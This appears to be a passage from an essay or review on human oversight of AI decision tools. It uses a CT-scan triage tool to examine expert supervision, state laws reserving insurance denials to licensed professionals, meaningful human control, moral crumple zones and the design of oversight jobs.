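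The expert's place in the process varies just as much. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) describes a method that collects expert feedback before the model is trained, so the expert need never see the model in use. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) reports that many scholars want an expert operator to oversee autonomous weapons and credit-scoring algorithms while they run, but questions whether this solves the problem of regulating such systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the wider term "human in the loop" to three origins: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorises serious actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses become training data.

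Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, come closest to the view in this section. They argue that in many systems described as "human-in-the-loop", the expert is actually in control and the AI supports her. They call these "AI-in-the-loop" systems and complain that researchers usually evaluate the machine's performance and neglect the expert's. A tool that is very accurate in the laboratory could still make a radiologist worse at reading scans, for example by drawing her attention away from the rest of the image.

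Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, build on this contrast. In their table, the AI-in-the-loop expert takes part continuously and has the final say. In a human-in-the-loop system, the AI makes most decisions and refers exceptions to a person. This definition conflicts with Baum and Laux's causal test, under which a person is in the loop only if no output can appear without her. A hospital that asks for an "expert in the loop" could therefore get a radiologist who makes every diagnosis or one who handles only the exceptions.

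### Supervisory control in aircraft and plants

Long before today's AI, engineers used the term "supervisory control" for an expert's direction of a machine assistant, by analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions and gets back summaries of the results. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (edited by Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) is the report of a workshop on the subject held by the US National Research Council. In its strict sense, the term means that one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer controls a physical process through its own sensors and actuators. A pilot who enters a new altitude into an autopilot is a supervisor in this sense. The broader sense also covers computers that only process data for display, a category that includes most of the CT tool's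 work.

The workshop report uses nuclear plants to show how people and machines divide the work. In an extreme emergency, electronics trigger safeguards such as coolant injection, and the human supervisor takes the follow-up actions. She manages less threatening failures entirely herself. According to the report, specialists then believed people were far better than any computer at handling non-routine situations, partly because nobody could write the criteria for good control as equations. That reason is weaker for today's AI, which can learn from examples without written criteria, but it still holds for situations the examples don't cover.

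Thomas Sheridan, who also co-wrote the ten-step scale of automation, divided the supervisor's work into five functions. In the CT example, they would look like this:

1. *Plan*: decide what the computer should do automatically and when to shut it down. The head of radiology decides that the tool will read adult head scans but not children's, and that the department will suspend it whenever a new scanner arrives.
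2. *Teach*, or "instruct" in the 1984 report: put the plan into the computer. The department enters the age limit and sets the score at which the tool raises a flag.
3. *Monitor*: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments. The radiologist compares the tool's highlights with the scan, and a colleague tracks how many flags it raises each day.
4. *Intervene*: break into the automatic process to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency. The radiologist overrides a "normal" score when she sees a bleed. If the tool starts to flag every scan, she switches it off and reads unaided.
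5. *Learn*: use the experience to plan better. The department finds that most misses come from one old scanner and stops using the tool on its images.

These functions run at different speeds. The supervisor alternates quickly between monitoring and making small adjustments, takes longer to give new instructions after an intervention, and changes her plans only slowly as she learns. In a short later statement in *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosing as a sixth function, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosing matters in radiology because a wrong output can come from one difficult scan or from a fault that will affect the next fifty patients, and the two call for different interventions.

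The comparison with a plant also shows how little the radiologist on the ward controls. She monitors and intervenes, but her head of department does the planning, and the provider may decide most of the settings. An expert who only signs reports controls much less than a pilot does.

Monitoring is also harder for a radiologist overseeing an AI tool than for a plant operator. The operator can check a gauge to see that the temperature is in range, but the radiologist has to read the scan to find out whether the tool's CT report is right, which is the task the tool was supposed to help with. She also learns from errors more slowly, since a missed bleed may come to light days later or never.

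Sheridan and Hennessy's report warns that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, whatever its actual reliability, and that those who trust it too little spend a lot of extra time checking it. The report also cites an experiment in which relatively inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer despite evidence in front of them that they could do it better and faster themselves. This is some support for wanting experts, but the report doesn't compare these operators with experienced ones, who might have made the same mistake.

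### Expertise in the task, the system and its failures

Expertise can mean at least three kinds of knowledge. Task expertise is the ability to read a head CT unaided. System expertise is knowing what the tool takes as input, what its score means and which patients its developers trained it on. Failure expertise is knowing which mistakes the tool makes in practice, on which scans, and what those mistakes look like.

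A person can know how a system works without knowing how it fails, or the reverse. An engineer can understand the tool's design in detail and not know that it misses small bleeds near the base of the skull on images from one scanner. A technician who has spent two years logging where its results differ from radiologists' readings may know this without being able to explain how the software works.

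One person seldom has expertise in the task, the system and its failures, because people acquire each in a different place. Radiologists learn the task over years of training and practice. The provider holds much of the knowledge about the system, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Failures show up only when somebody compares many outputs with what turned out to be true, and a radiologist who sees one patient at a time doesn't make that comparison.

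Task experts don't automatically learn the other skills that oversight requires. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of experts who helped to develop and evaluate AI systems, found that they often struggled because they had a limited grasp of AI concepts. It concludes that they need structured teaching about AI to contribute properly. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher interviewed by Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly said that judges have plenty of judicial training, but that there was little research on how to improve their judgement of AI advice.

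Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, think an organisation should decide what it wants oversight to achieve before choosing the overseer. If the goal is accuracy, the overseer needs to know the subject matter. If it is transparency, she needs to know how the system works, and if it is legal compliance, she needs to know the rules on automated decisions. Dinstein and Kim treat the authority to override the system as a separate question, since an expert may have been asked only to observe and report.

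This is sensible advice, but one of their examples shows how easily it goes wrong. They recommend someone with recruiting experience to oversee a tool that screens CVs, where the aims are fairness and transparency. An experienced recruiter can tell whether a particular candidate suits the job. But checking whether the tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men means looking across hundreds of applications, which requires someone who can analyse the tool's failures.

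Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires "competence" without specifying in what. A hospital could claim competence for either a radiologist with an hour's training on the tool or a data scientist who has never read a scan, since each has some of the skills the job needs. If the hospital can have only one of them, the radiologist seems better for checking individual patients, because the hospital can brief her on the tool's known failures in an afternoon, whereas teaching the data scientist radiology would take years. The data scientist may well be better for monitoring drift across thousands of scans.

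### Laws that reserve a decision to a licensed professional

Some American states require a licensed professional to oversee the use of AI in health insurance. Insurers often review whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, and many now use AI in that review. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) prohibits an AI system or other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary.

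The law also requires this person to review and consider the recommendation of the provider who asked for the treatment, and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must not base its determination solely on data about groups. These rules address the worry that a system may not account for what is unusual about a patient.

California requires health plans to file their review procedures with the regulator and disclose them to the public on request. When a plan refuses a treatment, its letter to the patient's doctor must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number. The plan must also track complaints and trends, and the software must be open to inspection. The regulator checks compliance during periodic on-site surveys and can fine a plan for each failure. A wilful violation by a plan is a crime. Insurers under the state's other regulator,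 the California Department of Insurance, had to file their current procedures by 1 August 2026, according to its *Instructions for Utilization Review Policies and Procedures Filings*, and the filings are public.

All of this can establish that a qualified person made the decision, but not how well she made it. SB 1120 requires periodic review of the software's accuracy, but it doesn't require health plans to measure how many wrong denials their doctors let through, and it sets no minimum time for a doctor's review.

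Other states have since passed comparable laws, including Arizona and Texas in 2025. Colorado's *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* became law in June 2026 and is due to take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes the laws of Iowa and Washington, both in force since the summer of 2026.

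| State | Who must decide on a denial | What the decision must rest on | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Licensed physician or health professional competent in the clinical issues | Provider's recommendation, medical history, individual circumstances | Public procedures, named reviewer, audits, surveys, fines |
| Arizona | The insurer's medical director | Individual review and independent medical judgement | Internal record of the director responsible |
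| Texas | No automated system, "wholly or partly" | Notice must state the clinical basis | Commissioner may audit at any time |
| Iowa | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer | AI not the sole basis; written reasons and criteria | Written statement of the reviewer's qualifications to the provider |
| Washington | Licensed physician or health professional | The same three things as in California | Reviewer's credentials disclosed; yearly report on AI-aided denials |
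| Colorado | Licensed or regulated professional competent in the clinical issues | Human review of the denial and of the plan's terms of coverage | Reviewer's qualifications disclosed to the state; audit logs |

These laws share a purpose, but their wording differs in ways that matter. The Arizona text forbids the medical director to rely "solely" on recommendations from any other source and doesn't mention AI, so it covers a colleague's advice as well as a machine's. She may still agree with the software every time if she reaches her own judgement, and an inspector would find it hard to tell that from routine approval. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that she no longer has to sign the denial of a prior authorisation, although the insurer must keep a record of who was responsible. Texas has the strictest of these laws, but it is unclear how much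 a doctor may draw on an AI summary before the system has "partly" made the decision.

The laws of California and Colorado require only task expertise of a reviewer. She must understand the patient's condition, but she doesn't have to know how the software works or for which patients it tends to be wrong. Both laws require the insurer to review the software's performance, but neither requires it to share the results with the reviewer.

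Doctors' interests also played a part. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120 (*CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere*, 2024). Crootof and colleagues' warning about professionals who present job protection as error correction applies here, but doctors don't all have the same interest. Those who ask for treatment want insurers to pay for it, while those who review denials work for the insurers. A licensed reviewer has the knowledge to spot a wrong denial, but her employer still has an interest in upholding it.

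### When the operator is also the overseer

Baum and Laux raise a more basic objection to the expert in control. A person who must act before the process can continue is part of that process. If it goes wrong, her contribution may be part of what went wrong, and she is badly placed to notice. They accept that someone can oversee a process she also runs, but they expect conflicts of role and interest and a greater risk of automation bias. Running the process makes her familiar with it, but she may lose the distance she needs to criticise it.

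Under these definitions, an overseer, in her role as overseer, is not a necessary link in the decision. California's insurance law requires a doctor's determination for every denial, so the doctor is a gate, however expert she is. The law has therefore added a better component to the process, but not an overseer.

Her expertise may not be independent of the system either. Baum and Laux ask whether a person could in principle have formed the same judgement by other means. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning could have done so. They contrast her with a clinician who has worked with a warning system in intensive care for so long that its predictions have shaped her own sense of which patients are in danger. Even when she overrides the system, she relies partly on what she learned from it. An expert like this can still catch a random glitch, but she is likely to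 miss an error that follows from the way the system represents risk, because she has come to think about risk in the same way.

Baum and Laux offer two remedies. One is to divide oversight into levels with separate overseers. The operator watches individual decisions as they happen, someone else reviews patterns across many decisions, and a third person checks compliance with the law. Gaube and colleagues describe how the first two levels connect. A radiologist who overrides a wrong output also reports the pattern, so that someone with a wider view can act on it. This would also ease the problem of finding one person with every kind of expertise, since the radiologist can supply knowledge of the task and the reviewer knowledge of the failures. California's law already has something like these levels in its duty to track complaints and in the regulator's surveys.

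The other remedy is to design the system to show when the operator's judgement disagrees with an independent benchmark. In radiology, the software could ask the radiologist for her own reading before it shows the tool's, and then highlight the differences. The tool could not directly shape her first reading, and the hospital would have a record of how often she changed her mind and whether she was right to. But if several years of using the tool had already shaped how she reads scans, her first reading would no longer be fully independent, and the hospital would need an occasional reading from somebody who doesn't use the tool.

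The objection also has a practical reply, which Baum and Laux accept. Sometimes the only plausible overseer is the person already running the process. A small hospital may have one radiologist at three in the morning, and only she can correct a report before somebody acts on it. The objection is a good reason to add another check but not to remove hers, and Baum and Laux don't suggest removing it. They treat the double role as a problem for designers to reduce, and neither of their remedies removes it completely.

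### The cost and scarcity of experts

Experts are expensive, and the expert account requires a lot of their time. There is little evidence on how much the licensed-professional laws cost. According to an Arizona Senate summary, the state's budget staff could not estimate the impact of the 2025 law in advance.

Suppose a department reads 1,000 head scans a week at six minutes each, which takes 100 hours. If a radiologist fully reads every scan herself, the AI tool may catch things she misses, but it saves none of those hours. A second expert who independently rereads every scan needs another 100 hours.

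Rereading a tenth of the scans takes only 10 hours, but the number of errors in that tenth depends heavily on how it is chosen. In the earlier example, 15 of the tool's 20 errors were among the 100 scans it marked as uncertain, whereas a random 100 would contain about two. A random sample is still worth some of the expert's time because it can reveal errors the tool made with high confidence and gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

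The insurance laws require a professional for denials but not for approvals. In California, staff without a licence may approve a request, and Colorado expressly allows AI to speed up approvals. This reserves experts' time for decisions where a missed error would leave a patient without necessary care. However, nobody with clinical training has to check an approval. A wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, but it can also expose a patient to a treatment she didn't need.

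Utah has removed the expert from some individual decisions. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes a pilot in which AI systems renew certain routine prescriptions on their own for patients with chronic conditions, under a state programme that evaluates how the systems perform. From January 2027, Utah will also require doctors to use independent medical judgement when they refuse a prior authorisation. The two policies are compatible if a renewal is routine enough that a doctor would rarely change it. But a patient's condition can change between renewals, and the system can respond only if someone has recorded the change.

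## The view that the overseer must be a free and responsible agent

An expert can see that an output is wrong and still approve it, because her manager wants the queue cleared or because she no longer trusts her own reading. Another view therefore requires the overseer to be a free and responsible agent who forms her own judgement of the output, can act on it, and answers for what she does. On this view, nobody is overseeing the tool if a hospital gives a radiologist the best training and an override button but punishes her whenever she presses it.

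### Human agency and human oversight

In Europe, this view usually appeals to the principle of "human agency and oversight", one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI that the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out in 2019. According to the summary that accompanies the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, the principle means that AI systems should empower people and let them make informed decisions. *Human agency and oversight*, by the EU research project PANELFIT, quotes the group's own wording, which derives the principle from respect for human autonomy and calls for AI systems to support the user's agency and allow for human oversight.

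Human agency and human oversight are separate demands, and they can concern different people. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) uses "human agency" for the broad idea that people should control the important parts of their lives. An AI system can undermine that control by deceiving or manipulating them. "Human oversight" is narrower and means that people supervise how a system works within a larger process, which is one way to further human agency.

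In the CT example, the patient exercises agency when he learns what the scan shows, asks what the doctor thinks and accepts or refuses surgery. The senior radiologist exercises agency when she judges the tool's output and changes it. She can do this without speaking to the patient, so her freedom doesn't guarantee his. The expert group's principle therefore supports having an overseer, but it doesn't settle how free the overseer must be.

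*Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary from In Principle, ties the two ideas more closely. Recital 27 of the AI Act repeats the expert group's principle, and the commentary interprets the Act as a deliberate choice to give humans primacy. On this reading, people keep their agency by having the final say over how AI systems are used. This reason for oversight would still apply even if the system made fewer mistakes than its overseer, unlike the reason given by the strict harm account. The commentary adds that only humans can understand the broader context in which a system operates. Better systems could make that claim about ability false, so the case for human primacy is stronger without it.

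### Active and passive agency

Kowald and colleagues also report a distinction between active and passive agency. People have passive agency when a system explains little or nothing about its decisions, or when they don't know what its interventions could lead to. They have active agency when they play a critical role in designing and running the system. Kowald and colleagues associate passive agency with a human on the loop or out of it, and active agency with a human in the loop or in command.

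But as rubber-stamping shows, a person's position in the process does not reliably show how much agency she has. A senior radiologist on the loop who knows where the tool fails and can have it suspended has far more influence over what happens to patients than a colleague in the loop who signs every report without reading it.

There are two main reasons to want active agency in an overseer. The first is that a check adds information only if the person checking could have reached a different conclusion. If the radiologist accepts every score, the ward learns nothing from her signature that it couldn't learn from the score. The second is that somebody has to answer for the result. Buddeberg writes in *Shared responsibility for the use of AI* that the majority position for now is that AI systems cannot bear responsibility, because they lack freedom and the ability to act according to reasons.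 If so, a person has to bear it, and it would be unfair to choose someone who had no freedom in the matter either.

### Meaningful human control

The debate on autonomous weapons made this problem urgent. Many participants demanded "meaningful human control" over such weapons without agreeing on what the phrase meant. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. They built on the idea that people control their actions, in the sense that matters for responsibility, when those actions come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

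The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The hospital uses the CT tool because patients with a bleed need treatment quickly. The tool tracks this reason if it moves a scan up the reading list because the scan shows signs of bleeding. If it has instead learned to favour images from a portable scanner, which the hospital used only for its sickest patients, its ranking will look sensible until the hospital starts to use that scanner for everyone. Even before that change, the tool was not tracking the hospital's reason, whether or not a radiologist was watching it.

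The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose that the tool misses a small bleed near the base of the skull. The radiologist who signed the report didn't know that the tool is weak there. The engineers knew, but didn't know that the hospital relied on it at night. The manager who bought it knew neither fact. All of them contributed to the harm, but none meets the condition. The hospital could fix this by giving the head of radiology the tool's failure record, the power to decide where it is used, and clear notice that she will answer for that decision.

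The person who satisfies the tracing condition therefore does not have to be the one at the screen. Meaningful human control thus requires less of the overseer than the view that she must herself be free and responsible, but it requires more of the organisation around her.

An objection to tracking is that the relevant reasons may not determine one correct response. A faint bright spot on the scan of a frail man of 88 could be a bleed, which is a reason to raise the alarm. But a transfer would exhaust him, surgeons would probably not operate, and another patient may need the bed. Doctors who agree on all of this can still disagree about what to do. If the reasons permit either response, two tools can both track them even if one always raises the alarm in such cases and the other never does. The tracking condition can rule out the tool that responds to the scanner instead of the blood, but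 it doesn't determine which of the other two the designer should build.

A defender can reply that control doesn't require a single right answer, since a driver controls her car even when several routes are equally good. This seems correct, but then somebody has to choose among the permissible responses and take responsibility for the choice, and the tracking condition doesn't identify that person. Tracking also becomes hard to test, because an output that one doctor would have changed is no longer evidence that the system has failed to respond to reasons.

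### Whether an effective overseer is a responsible one

Sterz and colleagues link responsibility directly to preventing harm. They define a person as morally responsible for something if and only if she has causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of her situation and self-control. These are three of their four conditions for effective oversight, so an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

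The equivalence follows from the definitions, so testing it means checking whether they fit cases where people already have a view about who was effective and who was responsible.

Reflexes are a possible counterexample to the claim that every effective overseer is responsible and well-intentioned. Sterz and colleagues discuss an overseer who sees that a factory robot is milliseconds from injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. She prevents the injury, but it is unclear whether she decided to act. They count her action as a real decision made in a split second. For readers who disagree, they offer a weaker definition of self-control, but admit that equating effective oversight with responsibility would then require an exception for reflexes.

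Other cases are harder for Sterz and colleagues. A radiologist might be so afraid of missing a bleed that she can't stop herself from reading every scan twice. She may catch more errors than her colleagues, but she lacks self-control by the paper's definition, because she couldn't choose to do otherwise. Another radiologist might hate the company that makes the tool and examine every output in the hope of embarrassing it. She could have an excellent hit rate despite having the wrong intentions. Sterz and colleagues could answer that a hospital can't rely on either of them, since the first will hold up the queue and the second has a motive to override correct outputs. This is plausible, but it only shows that effective overseers are *usually* responsible and well-intentioned.

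The reverse claim, that every responsible and well-intentioned overseer is effective, has a bigger problem. The overseer who turned 20 errors into 35 by overriding too readily could have had a working button, a good briefing on the tool, a full night's sleep and the best intentions. Most people would say she was responsible for her overrides, but she wasn't effective. Sterz and colleagues can reply that the bad result shows she didn't know enough. But then, on their definition, she wasn't responsible for the outcome either, and whenever a well-meaning overseer failed through ignorance, the failure itself would clear her of responsibility.

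Ordinary moral judgement sets a lower bar for responsibility. A person can be responsible if she knew enough to see that she should look more closely, even if she didn't know enough to get the answer right. If a radiologist skips her training on an AI tool, people will blame her for skipping it, even though she couldn't have known better when she used the tool. The equivalence between responsibility and effective oversight holds if "sufficient" has the same meaning on both sides, but effective oversight generally takes more knowledge. A hospital can therefore show that its overseer was responsible without showing that her oversight was effective.

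The definition is more useful for identifying who was *not* responsible. An overseer whose corrections nobody reads has no causal power, so she can't be responsible for the errors she failed to stop. Several people, such as the overseer and the deployer, can be responsible for the same risk if each meets the conditions. Sterz and colleagues leave out group responsibility for simplicity and warn against treating their definition as a blueprint for the law.

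### How much the human contributes

Whether someone has real influence depends partly on how the system involves her. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort arrangements by this influence, using ideas from computability theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve. They start from the oracle machine, an imaginary computer that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. In their model, the AI system is part of the machine and the person is the oracle. A question is "real" only if different answers could lead to different outputs. The power to stop the machine doesn't count, because stopping it produces no output.

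| Arrangement | What the machine asks the person | Route planner | CT tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | No real question; she can only let it finish or stop it | Driver takes the one route on offer or ignores it | Tool writes the report; radiologist releases or blocks it |
| Endpoint action | One real question at the end, and her answer is the output | Driver picks the fastest, cheapest or most reliable route | Tool gives a probability; radiologist makes the diagnosis |
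| Involved interaction | Several real questions, with no limit fixed in advance | Planner asks about the trip, and may end up suggesting a train | Radiologist mentions recent surgery, tool re-reads the area and asks for an older scan |

The route planner is Chiodo and colleagues' own example. In trivial monitoring, the output depends only on the input, regardless of who the person is. Endpoint action corresponds to a "many-one reduction", where the machine may consult the oracle (the person) once and must return the answer unchanged. Involved interaction corresponds to a "Turing reduction", where the machine may consult the oracle repeatedly and do its own computation in between. With the same oracle, a machine that can consult it repeatedly can solve more problems. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that involved interaction makes the fullest use of a given person's judgement and gives her more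 chances to notice a fault early. They want the law to require at least endpoint action, and ideally involved interaction.

Chiodo and colleagues point out that the mathematics does not account for the limits of real people. For a computer, a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to one question with 2²⁰ possible answers. A radiologist could work through the 20 questions in a few minutes, but nobody could choose from a list of more than a million options.

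Counting questions can also overstate a person's influence, because a designer could include questions the machine could answer by itself, such as asking the radiologist what one plus one is. Chiodo and colleagues class a lender's review as trivial monitoring because its staff considered only a credit score, although the review had looked like endpoint action. The verdict is sensible, but it depends on how the staff behaved, so an auditor couldn't have reached it by inspecting the software.

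The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, which involved an ordinary alarm system and no AI, shows that an outcome can depend on a person who lacks the knowledge and support to act on his own judgement. The alarm didn't alert the fire brigade automatically, so a person had to. The employee on duty was alone and on his third day in the job, and the message he received didn't give the exact location of the fire. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then phoned his manager instead of the fire brigade, which got the call more than half an hour after the alarm.

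Chiodo and colleagues describe an unavoidable trade-off in involved interaction: the more influence the person has, the harder it is to explain the result and to assign responsibility for it. The radiologist's answers change what the tool does next, and the tool's questions change how she looks at the scan. If they miss a bleed together, investigators can trace the sequence of steps in a log but may not be able to tell which one went wrong.

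That is convincing as a point about locating the error, but it doesn't follow that nobody is responsible. If two surgeons operate together and the patient dies, both may have to answer for it, even when nobody can say whose cut was fatal. In simpler arrangements, it can be too easy to blame someone, such as the radiologist who signed the report, whether or not she had any real chance of noticing the mistake.

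### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, described human operators as a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers. If the hospital's investigation ends with "human error", the tool can stay in use with its fault uncorrected.

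A person in a moral crumple zone is the opposite of the free and responsible overseer, because she has to answer for an outcome she lacked the power or knowledge to change. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, blaming her is a mistake about who was responsible. An organisation has an interest in making this mistake, since adding a signature line costs far less than giving someone the time and information to disagree.

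Chiodo and colleagues think courts should be very reluctant to hold the individual solely liable, however much she contributed. They make an exception for malice and serious negligence, but even then they hold the designers responsible for safeguards. They object, for example, that only the person at the wheel faced criminal liability when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

They point to British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, as a possible model. Workers had often been exposed by several employers, and doctors couldn't establish whose fibres had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure owed 30% of the damages. On this model, the toolmaker, the hospital and the radiologist would each pay for their share of the risk.

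Proportional shares are hard to set here because a court can count years of exposure, but nobody has a comparable measure for a confusing display, an understaffed night shift and a careless glance. They can also leave the victim without full compensation if one party can't pay. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later in 2006 for this sort of reason, letting victims claim the full amount from any one liable employer.

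The overseer should still bear some responsibility. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to have to explain their conduct may pay closer attention and try harder to understand the situation, though they may also feel more stress. A fair arrangement would hold the radiologist responsible for what she could have known and done, and the hospital for how much it enabled her to know and do.

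### Agency and the quality of the job

Even an overseer with real power may not use it if the work is tedious and seems pointless. Sterz and colleagues warn that people in badly designed jobs sometimes stop trying to understand what the system is doing, or override its outputs just to feel needed. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, go further and treat a badly designed job as itself a failure of oversight. They use five characteristics of good oversight work, drawn from research on job design:

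- **Stimulating:** the work uses a variety of skills and has a point.
- **Mastery:** the overseer understands the system and her role, and gets feedback on how she is doing.
- **Autonomous:** she has a say in how and when she does the work.
- **Relational:** she has contact with colleagues and with the people the system affects.
- **Tolerable:** the workload is manageable, and her role doesn't conflict with the AI's.

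To see how these hold up in a real job, Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped the course's 159 students with their exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, gave them four questionnaires, and held workshops after six and twelve weeks.

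The tutors had plenty of freedom and mostly found the workload manageable. But they found the task repetitive, felt cut off from the students, and couldn't tell whether their comments made a difference. Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them influence what students saw. In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes to address these complaints.

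| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Inbox with comments on the tutors' own feedback | Valued, but they wanted comments more often |
| One-off revision of the assistant's instructions, based on their feedback | Valued, but they wanted continuous changes |
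| Button to save a conversation for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| One-way messages to anonymous students | Used to correct specific problems, but created little connection |

After the changes, the tutors' mastery ratings all rose except one, which stayed the same. However, all but one tutor rated the work as no more relational than before, even though they praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suspect that the page made them notice how much contact was missing. The tutors also remained unsure whether their work had any effect. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can give overseers a sense of impact if their interventions don't visibly change the system. In the CT example, the hospital would have to act on the misses the senior radiologist reported and show her the results.

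Faas and colleagues acknowledge that eight people are far too few for statistical tests. All were advanced students in computing-related fields at one university, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks, near the end of term, when their other work was probably increasing. The study introduced six changes at once and had no comparison group, so the questionnaires can't show which change raised the ratings, or whether practice alone did.

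The study also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not what share of the assistant's mistakes they caught. It is decent evidence that oversight can feel pointless even to people who are free to do it their own way. It doesn't show that people oversee better when the job is better, although it would be surprising if boredom and doubt didn't affect their attention.

### Biased and inconsistent overseers

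As critics of this view would expect, the tutors' freedom also made their feedback inconsistent. Nobody had told them exactly how the assistant should behave, so they developed their own guidelines and contradicted each other. One tutor said that it felt "like giving an opinion", and noticed having criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. If free overseers disagree with each other and with themselves, the result for the people affected depends on who is on duty.

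In a hospital, this could do serious harm. If two equally skilled radiologists set different thresholds for overriding the tool, whether a patient with a doubtful scan was sent to the neurosurgical ward would depend on which of them was on duty.

Faas and colleagues blame the lack of a standard for what the system ought to do. Someone with the authority to set that standard has to do so and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, whichever overseer is looking at the case has to choose. Combining everyone's verdicts doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing how to combine them is also a value judgement.

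This resolves much of the inconsistency and clarifies what sort of freedom an overseer needs. The department can decide how many needless transfers it will accept to avoid one missed bleed, and the radiologist still has to judge whether the spot in front of her is fresh blood. She is no longer free to set the standard, but she had no special claim to do so, and she can still use her own judgment in each case. The standard won't suit every patient, and she may have good reasons to depart from it for the frail man of 88. A department that forbade this would lose one of the main benefits of having her there.

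Bias is harder to deal with, because some of it comes from the system and some from the overseer. A judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant is more likely to rate the risk as high and to notice facts that support the score. Asking overseers for their own reading before they see the system's, as in the CT example, may guard against this. Sterz and colleagues also discuss forcing people to think about a case for a while before they decide. This seems to reduce the effect of the score somewhat, although people like such systems less.

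But an overseer who is independent of the system is also freer to act on her own prejudices. The remedy has to come from the requirement that she answer for what she does. If the hospital records her approvals as well as her overrides, a colleague can check whether she dismisses the tool's warnings more often for some groups of patients than for others, and ask her why. She may do this without knowing it, even if her intentions are good.

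## The view that the human is there for the people affected

A fourth view holds that someone facing a serious decision, such as a prison sentence, the loss of a benefit or the refusal of a loan, has a claim to have a human make it, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. The strict harm account cannot accommodate this claim.

The usual defence of human judgement is that people notice disastrous errors of interpretation that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that this defence is plausible today but will weaken as the technology improves. Anyone who wants to keep human judges permanently therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy.

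### Dignity, reasons and role-reversibility

One such reason is dignity. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, argues for it in *Empathy, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (2019), a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. He writes that courts and government agencies have enormous power over people and owe them the chance to plead their case to someone who can feel what a prison stay or the loss of benefits would mean. He complains that the US Supreme Court's formula in *Mathews v. Eldridge* for how much procedure the state owes a person has frequently left dignity out. The formula weighs the person's interest, the risk of error and the government's costs, so it comes close to the harm account. Pasquale also appeals to an older principle, that whoever hears a case must decide it. A claimant hasn't had a hearing in this sense if she tells her story to a sympathetic officer who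 only types it into the software that decides.

But dignity may depend more on how people learn of a decision than on who makes it. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) recalls a hospital that used a robot with a video screen to tell a patient that he was dying. The family was upset, although the doctor on the screen was a real person. A patient with a head injury could reasonably want the most accurate tool to read her CT scan and a doctor in the room to tell her the result.

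A second reason is that people need to be given reasons they can dispute. A woman who is told she lost her housing benefit because of her income can reply that the office counted her brother's wages as hers. Her reply can help only if the stated reason is the one that produced the result, and if the result can be changed when that reason is wrong. Neither condition strictly requires a human. A simple program that compares income with a limit can report the real reason for its result more reliably than an official who decided on instinct and found a justification later. Human officials have an advantage when a claimant raises something nobody anticipated, but that advantage could shrink as AI systems improve.

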